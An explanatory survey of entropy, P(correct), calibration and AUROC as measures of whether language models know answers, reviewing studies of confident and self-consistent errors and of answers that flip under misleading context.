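# Probability on the Correct Answer Versus Entropy as a Sign of Robust Knowledge in AI Models

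## What do entropy and the probability of the correct answer measure?

Researchers compute entropy and the probability of the correct answer, or P(correct), from a language model's output, usually to judge how reliable its answers are. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. For any question, it therefore spreads probability over many possible answers. Entropy measures how widely that probability is spread, and P(correct) measures how much of it falls on the correct answer. Computing P(correct) also requires an answer key.

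Entropy often falls as the probability of the correct answer, P(correct), rises, because a capable model tends to be right when most of its probability is on one answer. But when a model is confident and wrong, both are low. This difference matters for research on robustness, meaning whether a model still answers correctly after someone changes its prompt or context. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, by Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026), found that P(correct) predicted the robustness of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, better than entropy did in nearly every comparison. The significance of that result depends on what each number measures.

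### From a question to a distribution over answers

The answer distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a question. It is easiest to get from a multiple-choice question. The prompt labels the options with letters and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher records the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark.

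Some probability always goes to tokens other than the answer letters, such as a space or the first word of an explanation. Suppose the four letters receive 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which leaves 0.20 elsewhere. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06. Zhao and colleagues rescale this way, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, defines both the raw and the rescaled figure. Rescaling hides how much probability the letters received in total. A model that gave each letter a tenth as much, with 92 percent of its probability on other tokens, would have the same four rescaled values.

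A researcher can also score the full text of each answer. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.40. In practice people add logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token j, given the question and the earlier tokens)

This penalises long answers, because every extra token lowers the product, and favours phrases that are common whatever the question. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares two corrections: dividing the log-probability by the number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. Both can improve a ranking of the options, but the corrected scores are no longer the model's probabilities, and the subtraction can produce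 a "probability" above 1.

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. If "computer" and "PC" are both good answers, they split the probability, and a worse answer with only one natural wording may score highest. Showing the options in the prompt largely removes the problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered it crucial to show the model the choices first, since otherwise "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president".

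Open questions have no list of options, so researchers estimate each answer's probability by asking the model the same question N times and taking the share of samples that give that answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this estimate. The estimate is coarse. An answer with a true probability of 0.95 will appear in all 30 of 30 samples about one time in five, so perfect agreement does not establish certainty. The estimate also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high.

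When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probabilities of its first token are a poor guide to the final answer, and probabilities taken after the reasoning are conditional on that particular piece of reasoning. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) argue in *The Cost of Reasoning* that these later probabilities increasingly reflect agreement with the model's own reasoning rather than its uncertainty about the answer. For example, if a model's reasoning leads to A half the time and to B half the time, and the model then gives the chosen letter a probability of 0.99, each reading shows near-certainty even though repeated sampling would show an even split.

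### Measures of peakedness

Peakedness is how concentrated the answer distribution is, whichever answer it favours. Entropy is the most common measure of it, and it builds on surprisal. The surprisal of an answer a is −log p(a), which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each answer weighted by the probability the model gives it:

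H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when each has a quarter of it.

A simpler measure is the top probability, max p(a), which is the probability of the answer the model ranks first. The margin is the top probability minus the runner-up's probability. Both usually agree with entropy about which of two distributions is more certain, but not always. Compare the distribution 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 with an even split between two options, 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0. The even split has lower entropy (1.00 bit against 1.71) because two of its options have zero probability. But it is less certain by the other two measures, with a top probability of 0.50 against 0.55 and a margin of zero against 0.40.

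For free text one can compute the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each token and then take the mean or the maximum across the answer, as Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, do. This counts hesitation over phrasing as if it were hesitation over the facts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with that. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that pass in both directions form a cluster c, which stands for one meaning. They then add up the probabilities within each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters:

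p(c) = Σ p(s), over the answers s in cluster c

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In their example, a model asked about the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. The check for whether two answers mean the same thing can be wrong. Against 300 hand-labelled generations, it was right 92.7 percent of the time on one question set and 95.5 percent on another.

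These measures can all be computed without an answer key because they don't depend on which answer is right. Swapping the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer therefore changes none of them, so entropy cannot identify the right answer.

### P(correct), a truth-aligned measure

A truth-aligned measure is one that researchers define or train by reference to which answers are correct. P(correct) is the plainest case. When a question has a single right answer, P(correct) is the probability of that answer. When it has several, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, add them up:

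P(correct) = Σ p(a), over all valid answers a

Summing the probability of every correct answer matters when a question has more than one. Kadavath and colleagues include the request "Name a celebrated civil rights leader" in one of their prompts. Suppose a model gives Martin Luther King 0.50, Gandhi 0.25 and Rosa Parks 0.25. The entropy is 1.5 bits, which looks like considerable doubt, but P(correct) is 1 because all three answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same effect in programming tasks, where they estimated entropy from 200 samples per question. Their larger models wrote many different programs that all worked, and entropy became a worse guide to whether a model could solve a task as the models grew.

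Published figures for P(correct) can also differ because of rescaling. Qian and colleagues report both the correct option's raw probability and its share of the options' total. If the correct string has a raw probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones have 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the correct option's share is 0.50.

The contrast is older in image classification. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) compare the "maximum class probability" (the top probability) with the "true class probability" (P(correct)). They point out that, with K options, a P(correct) above 1/2 guarantees that the model's first choice is right, and a value below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. Between these values, the first choice may be right or wrong. With four options, for example, a model is right with a P(correct) of 0.30 if the other options have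 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong with a P(correct) of 0.45 if another option has 0.50. Because nobody knows the true class when the model is in use, Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate P(correct).

A four-option question with one right answer shows how the measures behave.

| Case | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Entropy (bits) | Top probability | Margin | P(correct) |
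|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 on one, 0.01 on the other two | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Hesitant and right | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Entropy, top probability and margin are identical for the confident right answer and the confident error. Ranking answers from lowest to highest entropy also puts the confident error ahead of the hesitant right answer, which has seven times the entropy. P(correct) puts the three cases in the desired order, but calculating it requires the answer key.

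When there is only one right answer and it is the model's first choice, P(correct) equals the top probability. The two differ only when the model's first choice is wrong, so anything P(correct) adds to the top probability comes from giving those questions lower scores.

Entropy is still lower on average for correct answers. On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports a mean entropy of 0.84 nats for correct answers and 1.57 for incorrect ones. The standard deviations, 0.76 and 0.51, are large enough that the two groups overlap considerably.

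### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge confidence scores in two ways. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 50 answers with probability 0.9 and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 with probability 0.6 and gets 30 right, the gap is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the error is 0.05.

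A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with probability 0.97, about three will be wrong, and the peakedness of their distributions won't distinguish them from the correct ones. Entropy is not a probability, so we can assess its calibration only after using questions with known answers to convert it into one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against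 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same.

In the four-option example, with right answers as the positive cases, low entropy ties on one pair and ranks the other incorrectly, for an AUROC of 0.25. P(correct) has an AUROC of 1.00. Three invented cases prove nothing about real models, but they show how large a gap confident errors can create between the two measures.

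AUROC also depends on how one obtains the distribution. Seifi and colleagues used the maximum token entropy to detect wrong short answers from models that read images. For the same answers, the AUROC was 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. A low AUROC for entropy may therefore be due to the choice of temperature.

### Correct now and correct later

An AUROC means little unless we know what the score is supposed to predict. Corbière and colleagues study failure prediction, which is predicting whether the answer a model has given is right or wrong. A system that can predict this may use it to decide whether to keep the answer or pass the question to a human.

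Robustness is a question about what happens next. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, put multiple-choice questions to seven models, kept only the ones that a model answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option, and asked again. Their flip rate is a conditional probability:

flip rate = P(final answer wrong, given that the first answer was right)

The figure ranged from 17.5 percent for the steadiest model to 97.3 percent for the least steady. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter in one of their tests in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*. They keep the items that a model gets right in the original wording and check them under other wordings, formats, contexts and languages.

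A score can predict failures well without measuring robustness. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that one model answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context reduced accuracy on these questions to 33.8 percent. The sampled P(correct) and the agreement between samples were both 1 for every question, so neither could have been used to predict which answers would stay correct.

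Predicting which questions a model will get right after the change, without first removing those it got wrong before, mixes the two tasks. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After a misleading hint, 50 of those 70 answers are still right, and 5 of the other 30 have become right. A score that is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong contains no information about stability, yet over all 100 questions it predicts correctness after the hint with an AUROC of 0.73. Over the 70 questions the model first got right, the score is constant, so its AUROC is 0.50.

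P(correct) is high only when the model's first answer is right, so it carries information about correctness that entropy lacks. On questions the model first answered correctly, P(correct) no longer has this advantage, because it is just the top probability, which you can read without an answer key.

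## Why does low entropy not imply a correct answer?

Reshuffling the probabilities among the K options does not change the entropy, because it only reorders the terms of the sum −Σ p log p. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the 0.97 falls on the correct answer in only one of the four possible placements. P(correct) averages 0.25 over these placements, as it would for any other set of four probabilities, however peaked.

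Nothing in the entropy formula connects low entropy with correct answers. Any connection comes from training, which tends to move probability towards correct answers. The connection therefore depends on the model and the question, and it can fail. Zhao and colleagues say such failures probably explain why P(correct) did better than entropy in their experiment.

### What entropy does fix

Entropy still restricts P(correct) quite tightly. Let t be the top probability, and treat the choice of an answer as two steps: first whether it is the top answer, and then, if not, which of the others it is. The entropy splits in the same way:

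H = h(t) + (1 − t) R

Here h(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t) is the entropy of the first step, and R is the entropy of the other options after rescaling them to sum to 1. R is zero when one rival has all the remaining probability, and it reaches its maximum, log(K − 1), when the rivals have equal shares. Therefore:

h(t) ≤ H ≤ h(t) + (1 − t) log(K − 1)

With four options and an entropy of 0.5 bits, the top probability t must be between about 0.890 and 0.926. It must be above 1/2 because entropy is an average of surprisals and no answer has a lower surprisal than the top one, so a t of 1/2 or less would give an entropy of at least 1 bit. Above 1/2, the lower and upper bounds on entropy, h(t) and h(t) + (1 − t) log 3, both fall as t rises. Solving h(t) = 0.5 therefore gives the lower limit on t, 0.890, with the other 0.110 all on one rival. Solving h(t) + (1 − t) log 3 = 0.5 gives the upper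 limit, 0.926, with about 0.025 on each rival.

If the top answer is right, P(correct) equals t and lies between 0.890 and 0.926. If the top answer is wrong, the right one has only a share of the remainder, which is at most 0.110. Values between 0.110 and 0.890 are impossible. The same calculation for other entropies gives these ranges:

| Entropy (bits, four options) | P(correct) if the top answer is right | P(correct) if the top answer is wrong |
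|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.958 to 0.969 | 0 to 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0.890 to 0.926 | 0 to 0.110 |
| 0.75 | 0.785 to 0.873 | 0 to 0.215 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 to 0.811 | 0 to 0.500 |

As entropy falls, the two possible ranges of P(correct) shrink and move apart. At very low entropy, P(correct) is close to either 1 or 0, and we cannot tell which from entropy alone.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) publish a similar table for five options in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They study how to remove facts from a language model, so they first need to know which facts it holds. At 0.5 bits, P(correct) ranges from 0.890 to 0.931 in their table; an extra wrong option raises only the upper limit. The table has no second range because they count a fact as known only if the entropy is low and the correct option has the highest probability, and checking the latter requires the answer key.

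In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) use the upper limit on entropy as a reference curve. The curve describes an ideal model that gives the right option a probability c and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. A P(correct) of 0.01 corresponds to an entropy of 1.65 bits on the curve, but a confident error with the same P(correct) can have an entropy of only 0.24 bits. Radha and Goktas interpret points below the curve as overconfidence, which is reasonable. However, using the curve to infer P(correct) from entropy requires assuming that confident errors don't occur.

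*Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does infer correctness from low entropy. Its system searches a user's past conversations and uses the entropy of the candidates' scores to help decide whether a quick search is enough. The paper's "entropy certificate for correctness" is meant to guarantee that low entropy implies a high top probability, and therefore a successful search. The proof is wrong because it inverts the upper limit on the top probability, when a guarantee needs the lower limit. A corrected proof would still guarantee only a peaked distribution, because the argument assumes that the top item is the relevant one. The system's measured performance doesn't depend on the proof.

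### When P(correct) settles the question

P(correct) does not always determine whether the top answer is right either. The two guarantees from Corbière and colleagues hold because the probabilities sum to 1. If P(correct) is above 1/2, the other answers total less than 1/2, so none can be more probable than the right one. If it is below 1/K, the average of the K probabilities, some wrong answer must be above that average and therefore more probable than the right one.

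When P(correct) is between 1/K and 1/2, whether the right answer comes first depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. A P(correct) of 0.40 is enough if the three wrong options have 0.20 each, but 0.45 is not enough if they have 0.50, 0.03 and 0.02. Ranking these two cases by P(correct) would therefore place the one the model gets wrong above the one it gets right. The signed margin, which is the right answer's probability minus that of the most probable wrong option, is 0.20 in the first case and −0.05 in the second. It is positive exactly when the right answer comes first. The ordinary margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, is never negative, so it cannot show whether the top answer is right.

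Corbière and colleagues also propose dividing P(correct) by the top probability. The ratio is 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one (0.90 in the second case above), so it separates right answers from wrong ones but can't show which right answers are most secure.

The uncertain zone matters less when entropy is low. With four options, P(correct) can lie between 1/4 and 1/2 only if the entropy is at least 0.81 bits. With ten options, the zone runs from 1/10 to 1/2, and the minimum entropy is 0.47 bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong answers hardly overlapped in P(correct). They suggest this is because the network is overconfident and so rarely gives the right class an intermediate probability.

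Both guarantees also depend on how the researcher computes P(correct). The 1/K rule holds only if the probabilities are rescaled over the options. If the four letters have raw probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the right answer can rank first with only 0.05, which is below 1/4. The 1/2 rule holds only if there is a single right answer. If three valid answers have 0.20 each and a wrong one has 0.40, P(correct) is 0.60 but the top answer is wrong.

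### Surprisal of the truth against entropy

In one setting, low entropy does guarantee few errors. Information theorists have long studied how the error rate of the best possible guess depends on the uncertainty that remains once the evidence is in. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) traces the lower bound on error to Robert Fano, who proposed it in 1952, and the upper bound, less certainly, to Kovalevskij in 1965. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) states Fano's inequality, which for K options and an error rate e is:

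H(truth, given the evidence) ≤ h(e) + e log(K − 1)

With four options and an average entropy of 0.5 bits, even the best guesser is wrong at least 7.4 percent of the time. For entropies of up to 1 bit, the best guesser's error rate is at most half the entropy, or 25 percent here. It reaches that maximum if the evidence settles half of the questions completely and leaves an even choice between two answers on the other half.

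The entropy in these bounds is calculated from how often each answer is true given the evidence, while a language model's entropy is calculated from its own probabilities. The upper bound on error therefore applies to a model only if its probabilities match those frequencies.

One way to look for a mismatch is to compare entropy with the surprisal of the truth, −log P(correct). Entropy is the surprisal that a model would have on average if its own probabilities were accurate. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) defines the difference between the two as the relative cross-entropy:

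RC = −log P(correct) − H

For a perfectly calibrated model, RC averages zero. Consider 100 questions on which a model's probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The correct answer has a surprisal of 0.04 bits when the model is right and 6.64 bits when it is wrong. The entropy is 0.24 bits either way, so RC is −0.20 when the model is right and 6.40 when it is wrong. If the model is right 97 times, the 3 positive values cancel the 97 negative ones. If it is right only 90 times, the average surprisal rises to 0.70 bits while the entropy stays at 0.24, so RC averages 0.46 bits. A positive average indicates overconfidence, and a negative one indicates underconfidence.

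The same paper proves a lower bound on RC for a given P(correct). With four options and a P(correct) of 0.01, RC is at least 5.0 bits, no matter how the model divides the other 0.99 among the three wrong options. A few such errors can dominate the average.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for whole passages of text, treating what a person actually wrote as the "truth". It uses perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, which one can think of as the number of plausible next words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on text it generated itself, which means its entropy was too high.

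Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison on encyclopedia articles, stories and code, using four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Before instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, the models again had too much entropy, and the excess grew with passage length. On the articles and stories, larger models were hardly better. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the surprisal of human text, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low. These results show that ordinary training can leave entropy either above or below surprisal. They don't measure how often a model answers questions wrongly, because they are about imitating human writing, which may itself be false.

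If a model's average entropy equals its average surprisal, that is weak evidence of calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two-option questions with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and is right on 85 percent of the first group and 83 percent of the second. It is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, yet both averages are 0.675 bits. Comparing the averages separately at each level of confidence would reveal both errors.

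Average surprisal and entropy are also easy to make equal. Braverman and colleagues prove that adjusting a single number is enough. They raise the probability of every passage to the same power, rescale the results to sum to 1, and choose the power that minimises the average surprisal of real text. At the minimum, the slope of that average with respect to the power is zero. This requires real text and text drawn from the adjusted model to have the same average log-probability, which makes surprisal and entropy equal.

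For a multiple-choice question, the same adjustment amounts to changing the temperature. This never changes the order of the options, so a wrong answer ranked first stays first. A single temperature may also leave some miscalibration. When Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of two models, the expected calibration error fell from 0.144 to 0.062 in the first but only from 0.077 to 0.075 in the second.

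Even a fully calibrated model's scores can leave out useful information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected surprisal of the truth into three parts: miscalibration, the information lost by reducing a question to a score, and the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question, and is right on all the history questions and on 80 percent of an equal number of chemistry questions. It is right 90 percent of the time overall, so it is calibrated, and its average surprisal equals its entropy of 0.469 bits. If the subject is the only other information available, 0.108 bits of this surprisal come from ignoring the subject, and the other 0.361 bits would remain even if we used it. The entropy is the same for every question, so it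 cannot show that the chemistry answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Two propositions about entropy and correctness

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, express the problem in terms of mutual information. The mutual information between a score S and correctness C is the average amount by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether a response is right. If p is the share of right responses, their first proposition is:

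|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √( I(C, S) / (2p(1 − p)) )

The proof first shows that AUROC can differ from 1/2 by no more than the distance between the score distributions for right and wrong responses. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to show that this distance must be small when the mutual information is small.

Suppose half of the responses are correct. If the score carries 0.01 nats of information about correctness, its AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. An AUROC of 0.80 requires at least 0.045 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693.

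An AUROC near chance doesn't prove that entropy is uninformative. Suppose all right answers had middling entropy, while half of the wrong ones had very low entropy (confident errors) and half had very high entropy (guesses). Entropy would then identify every wrong answer, but its AUROC would be 0.50, because AUROC measures only whether right answers tend to have higher or lower entropy than wrong ones.

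The second proposition is that, for any ε above zero, a model can exist whose entropy carries at most ε of information about correctness. By the first proposition, the AUROC of entropy can therefore be arbitrarily close to chance. Srey and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model. For each question, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of two responses, one right and one wrong, that begin identically. The next token is certain everywhere except where the responses diverge, where the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy is therefore the same along both responses and carries no information about which one the model produced.

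That already proves the proposition. Srey and colleagues then mix in an arbitrary second model, which could be a real one, and show that the information stays below ε if the second model's share is small enough. To guarantee an AUROC within 0.05 of chance, their inequality requires the real model to supply at most about one response in 8,600. The inequality is loose, and a more direct calculation raises the limit to about one in 40, but even then nearly all the responses come from the artificial coin toss.

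The model in this construction is evenly divided between two answers, so the construction is also not an example of confident error. Its 1 bit of entropy would look low if averaged over a long response, since over 20 tokens it comes to 0.05 bits per token. P(correct) is 1/2 for every question, so it cannot predict which responses will be right either. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer P(correct) to entropy.

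Entropy stays the same when two answers swap probabilities, so it can be equally low on questions a model gets right and questions it gets wrong. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.97 on every four-option question and each wrong answer 0.01. If we swap the right answer's probability with a wrong answer's on a random half of the questions, the entropy is still 0.24 bits on every question, so its AUROC for predicting whether the top answer is right is 0.50. P(correct) is now 0.01 on that half and still 0.97 on the other, so its AUROC is 1.

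An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often. One could just as easily construct a model whose distribution is peaked whenever it is right and nearly flat whenever it is wrong, and entropy would then predict correctness perfectly. Experiments are needed to determine where real models fall between these extremes.

Srey and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Low entropy predicted a right answer with an AUROC above 0.65 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Its AUROC was 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so low entropy was more typical of its wrong answers than of its right ones. By the first proposition, a result this far below chance also requires information about correctness,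 and reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.66. But Ministral-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.87 on the same questions without reversal, and only labelled answers could show which model's score needed reversing.

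## How often are language models confident and wrong?

Language models regularly give wrong answers with high confidence, but how often depends on what counts as confident. Researchers have measured confidence by the agreement between repeated samples, the probability of the answer's first token, and the model's stated confidence. Each measure identifies a different set of answers as confident, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Most of the detailed measurements come from small models released in 2024 or 2025.

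### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model keeps repeating it. They compare the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at each step, with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They use the two-way test from Kuhn and colleagues to check whether the answers mean the same thing. A wrong greedy answer is self-consistent if all 15 samples agree with it, and inconsistent otherwise.

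This standard is looser than it seems, because a temperature of 0.5 squares every token probability before rescaling. Suppose a model has two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.94, and it appears in all 15 samples about 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, that would happen less than 4 percent of the time. Some self-consistent errors may therefore occur even when the model gives other answers substantial probability.

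Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 8 and 10, the self-consistent share rises from 25 to 56 percent.

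To find out whether confidence measures can detect these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each combination of four models and two question sets. The two test sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers were all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The table gives the range over all eight combinations. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

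| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Much of the fall in semantic entropy's AUROC follows from the definition. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy over their meanings is zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Two of the eight published values are slightly above 0.5, so the entropy in the experiment was not exactly zero for every self-consistent error, but the argument still explains why all eight are near or below chance.

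The results for token probability are more informative, because a model can repeat a wrong answer in every sample and still give it a lower probability than it gives its right answers. In practice, the difference in probability was small. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed well above chance.

If the right answers are the same in both test sets, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the two values, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With values of 0.88 and 0.46, the small model in the example above would have an overall AUROC of about 0.78, and the larger one about 0.65. Semantic entropy could therefore become a worse error detector as models improve, even if it remained just as good at detecting inconsistent errors.

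### What semantic entropy is for

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations" and did not expect it to catch self-consistent errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

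"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" excludes three kinds of error from its scope: errors a model makes consistently because its training data contained misconceptions, falsehoods it produces because training rewarded them, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. The paper also warns that its method does not guarantee factual answers. An AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors confirms this stated limit and is evidence against treating low semantic entropy as a general sign of truth.

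This limit matters less if most errors are arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting any wrong answer, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. It also beat a classifier trained on the models' activations (0.687), which could in principle detect consistent errors too. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a principal category of error. That inference depends on how good the classifier was, and the trained classifiers in Tan and colleagues' experiment beat semantic entropy in most comparisons, even on inconsistent errors.

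Farquhar and colleagues also found that the AUROC barely changed with model size, staying between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A growing share of self-consistent errors should have lowered it. Their models were older (LLaMA 2, Falcon and the first Mistral), and their questions called for sentence-length answers, so the two studies may have measured different mixtures of errors.

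### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it normally answers correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

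The first step is to establish what a model knows. The model sees three worked examples and then answers the question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six responses match the reference exactly. Most questions were answered either correctly all six times or incorrectly all six times. Llama 3.1 8B got 66 percent of the TriviaQA questions right every time and 31 percent wrong every time, with mixed results on the other 3 percent.

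In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues test this classification by changing the model's internal activations. They compute the average difference between its activations on right and wrong answers, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent of those on questions the model had failed six times. This gap supports the classification, although most errors on supposedly known questions remained.

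The known questions are then asked again with a different introduction. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* uses either a child's request for help with a school project or a story, with deliberate typing errors, about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds more ordinary introductions, including plain instructions to be accurate. For example, Mistral 7B normally places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" after an instruction to be factual and precise. The models answered between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, question set and type of introduction.

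Both papers then count how many of these errors the model made with certainty, which they measure in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they choose the cut-off that puts the fewest answers on the wrong side, with wrong answers belonging below it and right answers above. Errors above the cut-off count as certain. Suppose four wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and four right ones have 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95. A cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7 misplaces only the wrong answer at 0.9, so one error in four counts as certain. Simhi and colleagues use equal numbers of right and wrong answers to choose the cut-off. With the natural mixture, in which wrong answers are rare, the cut-off would be lower and more errors would count as certain.

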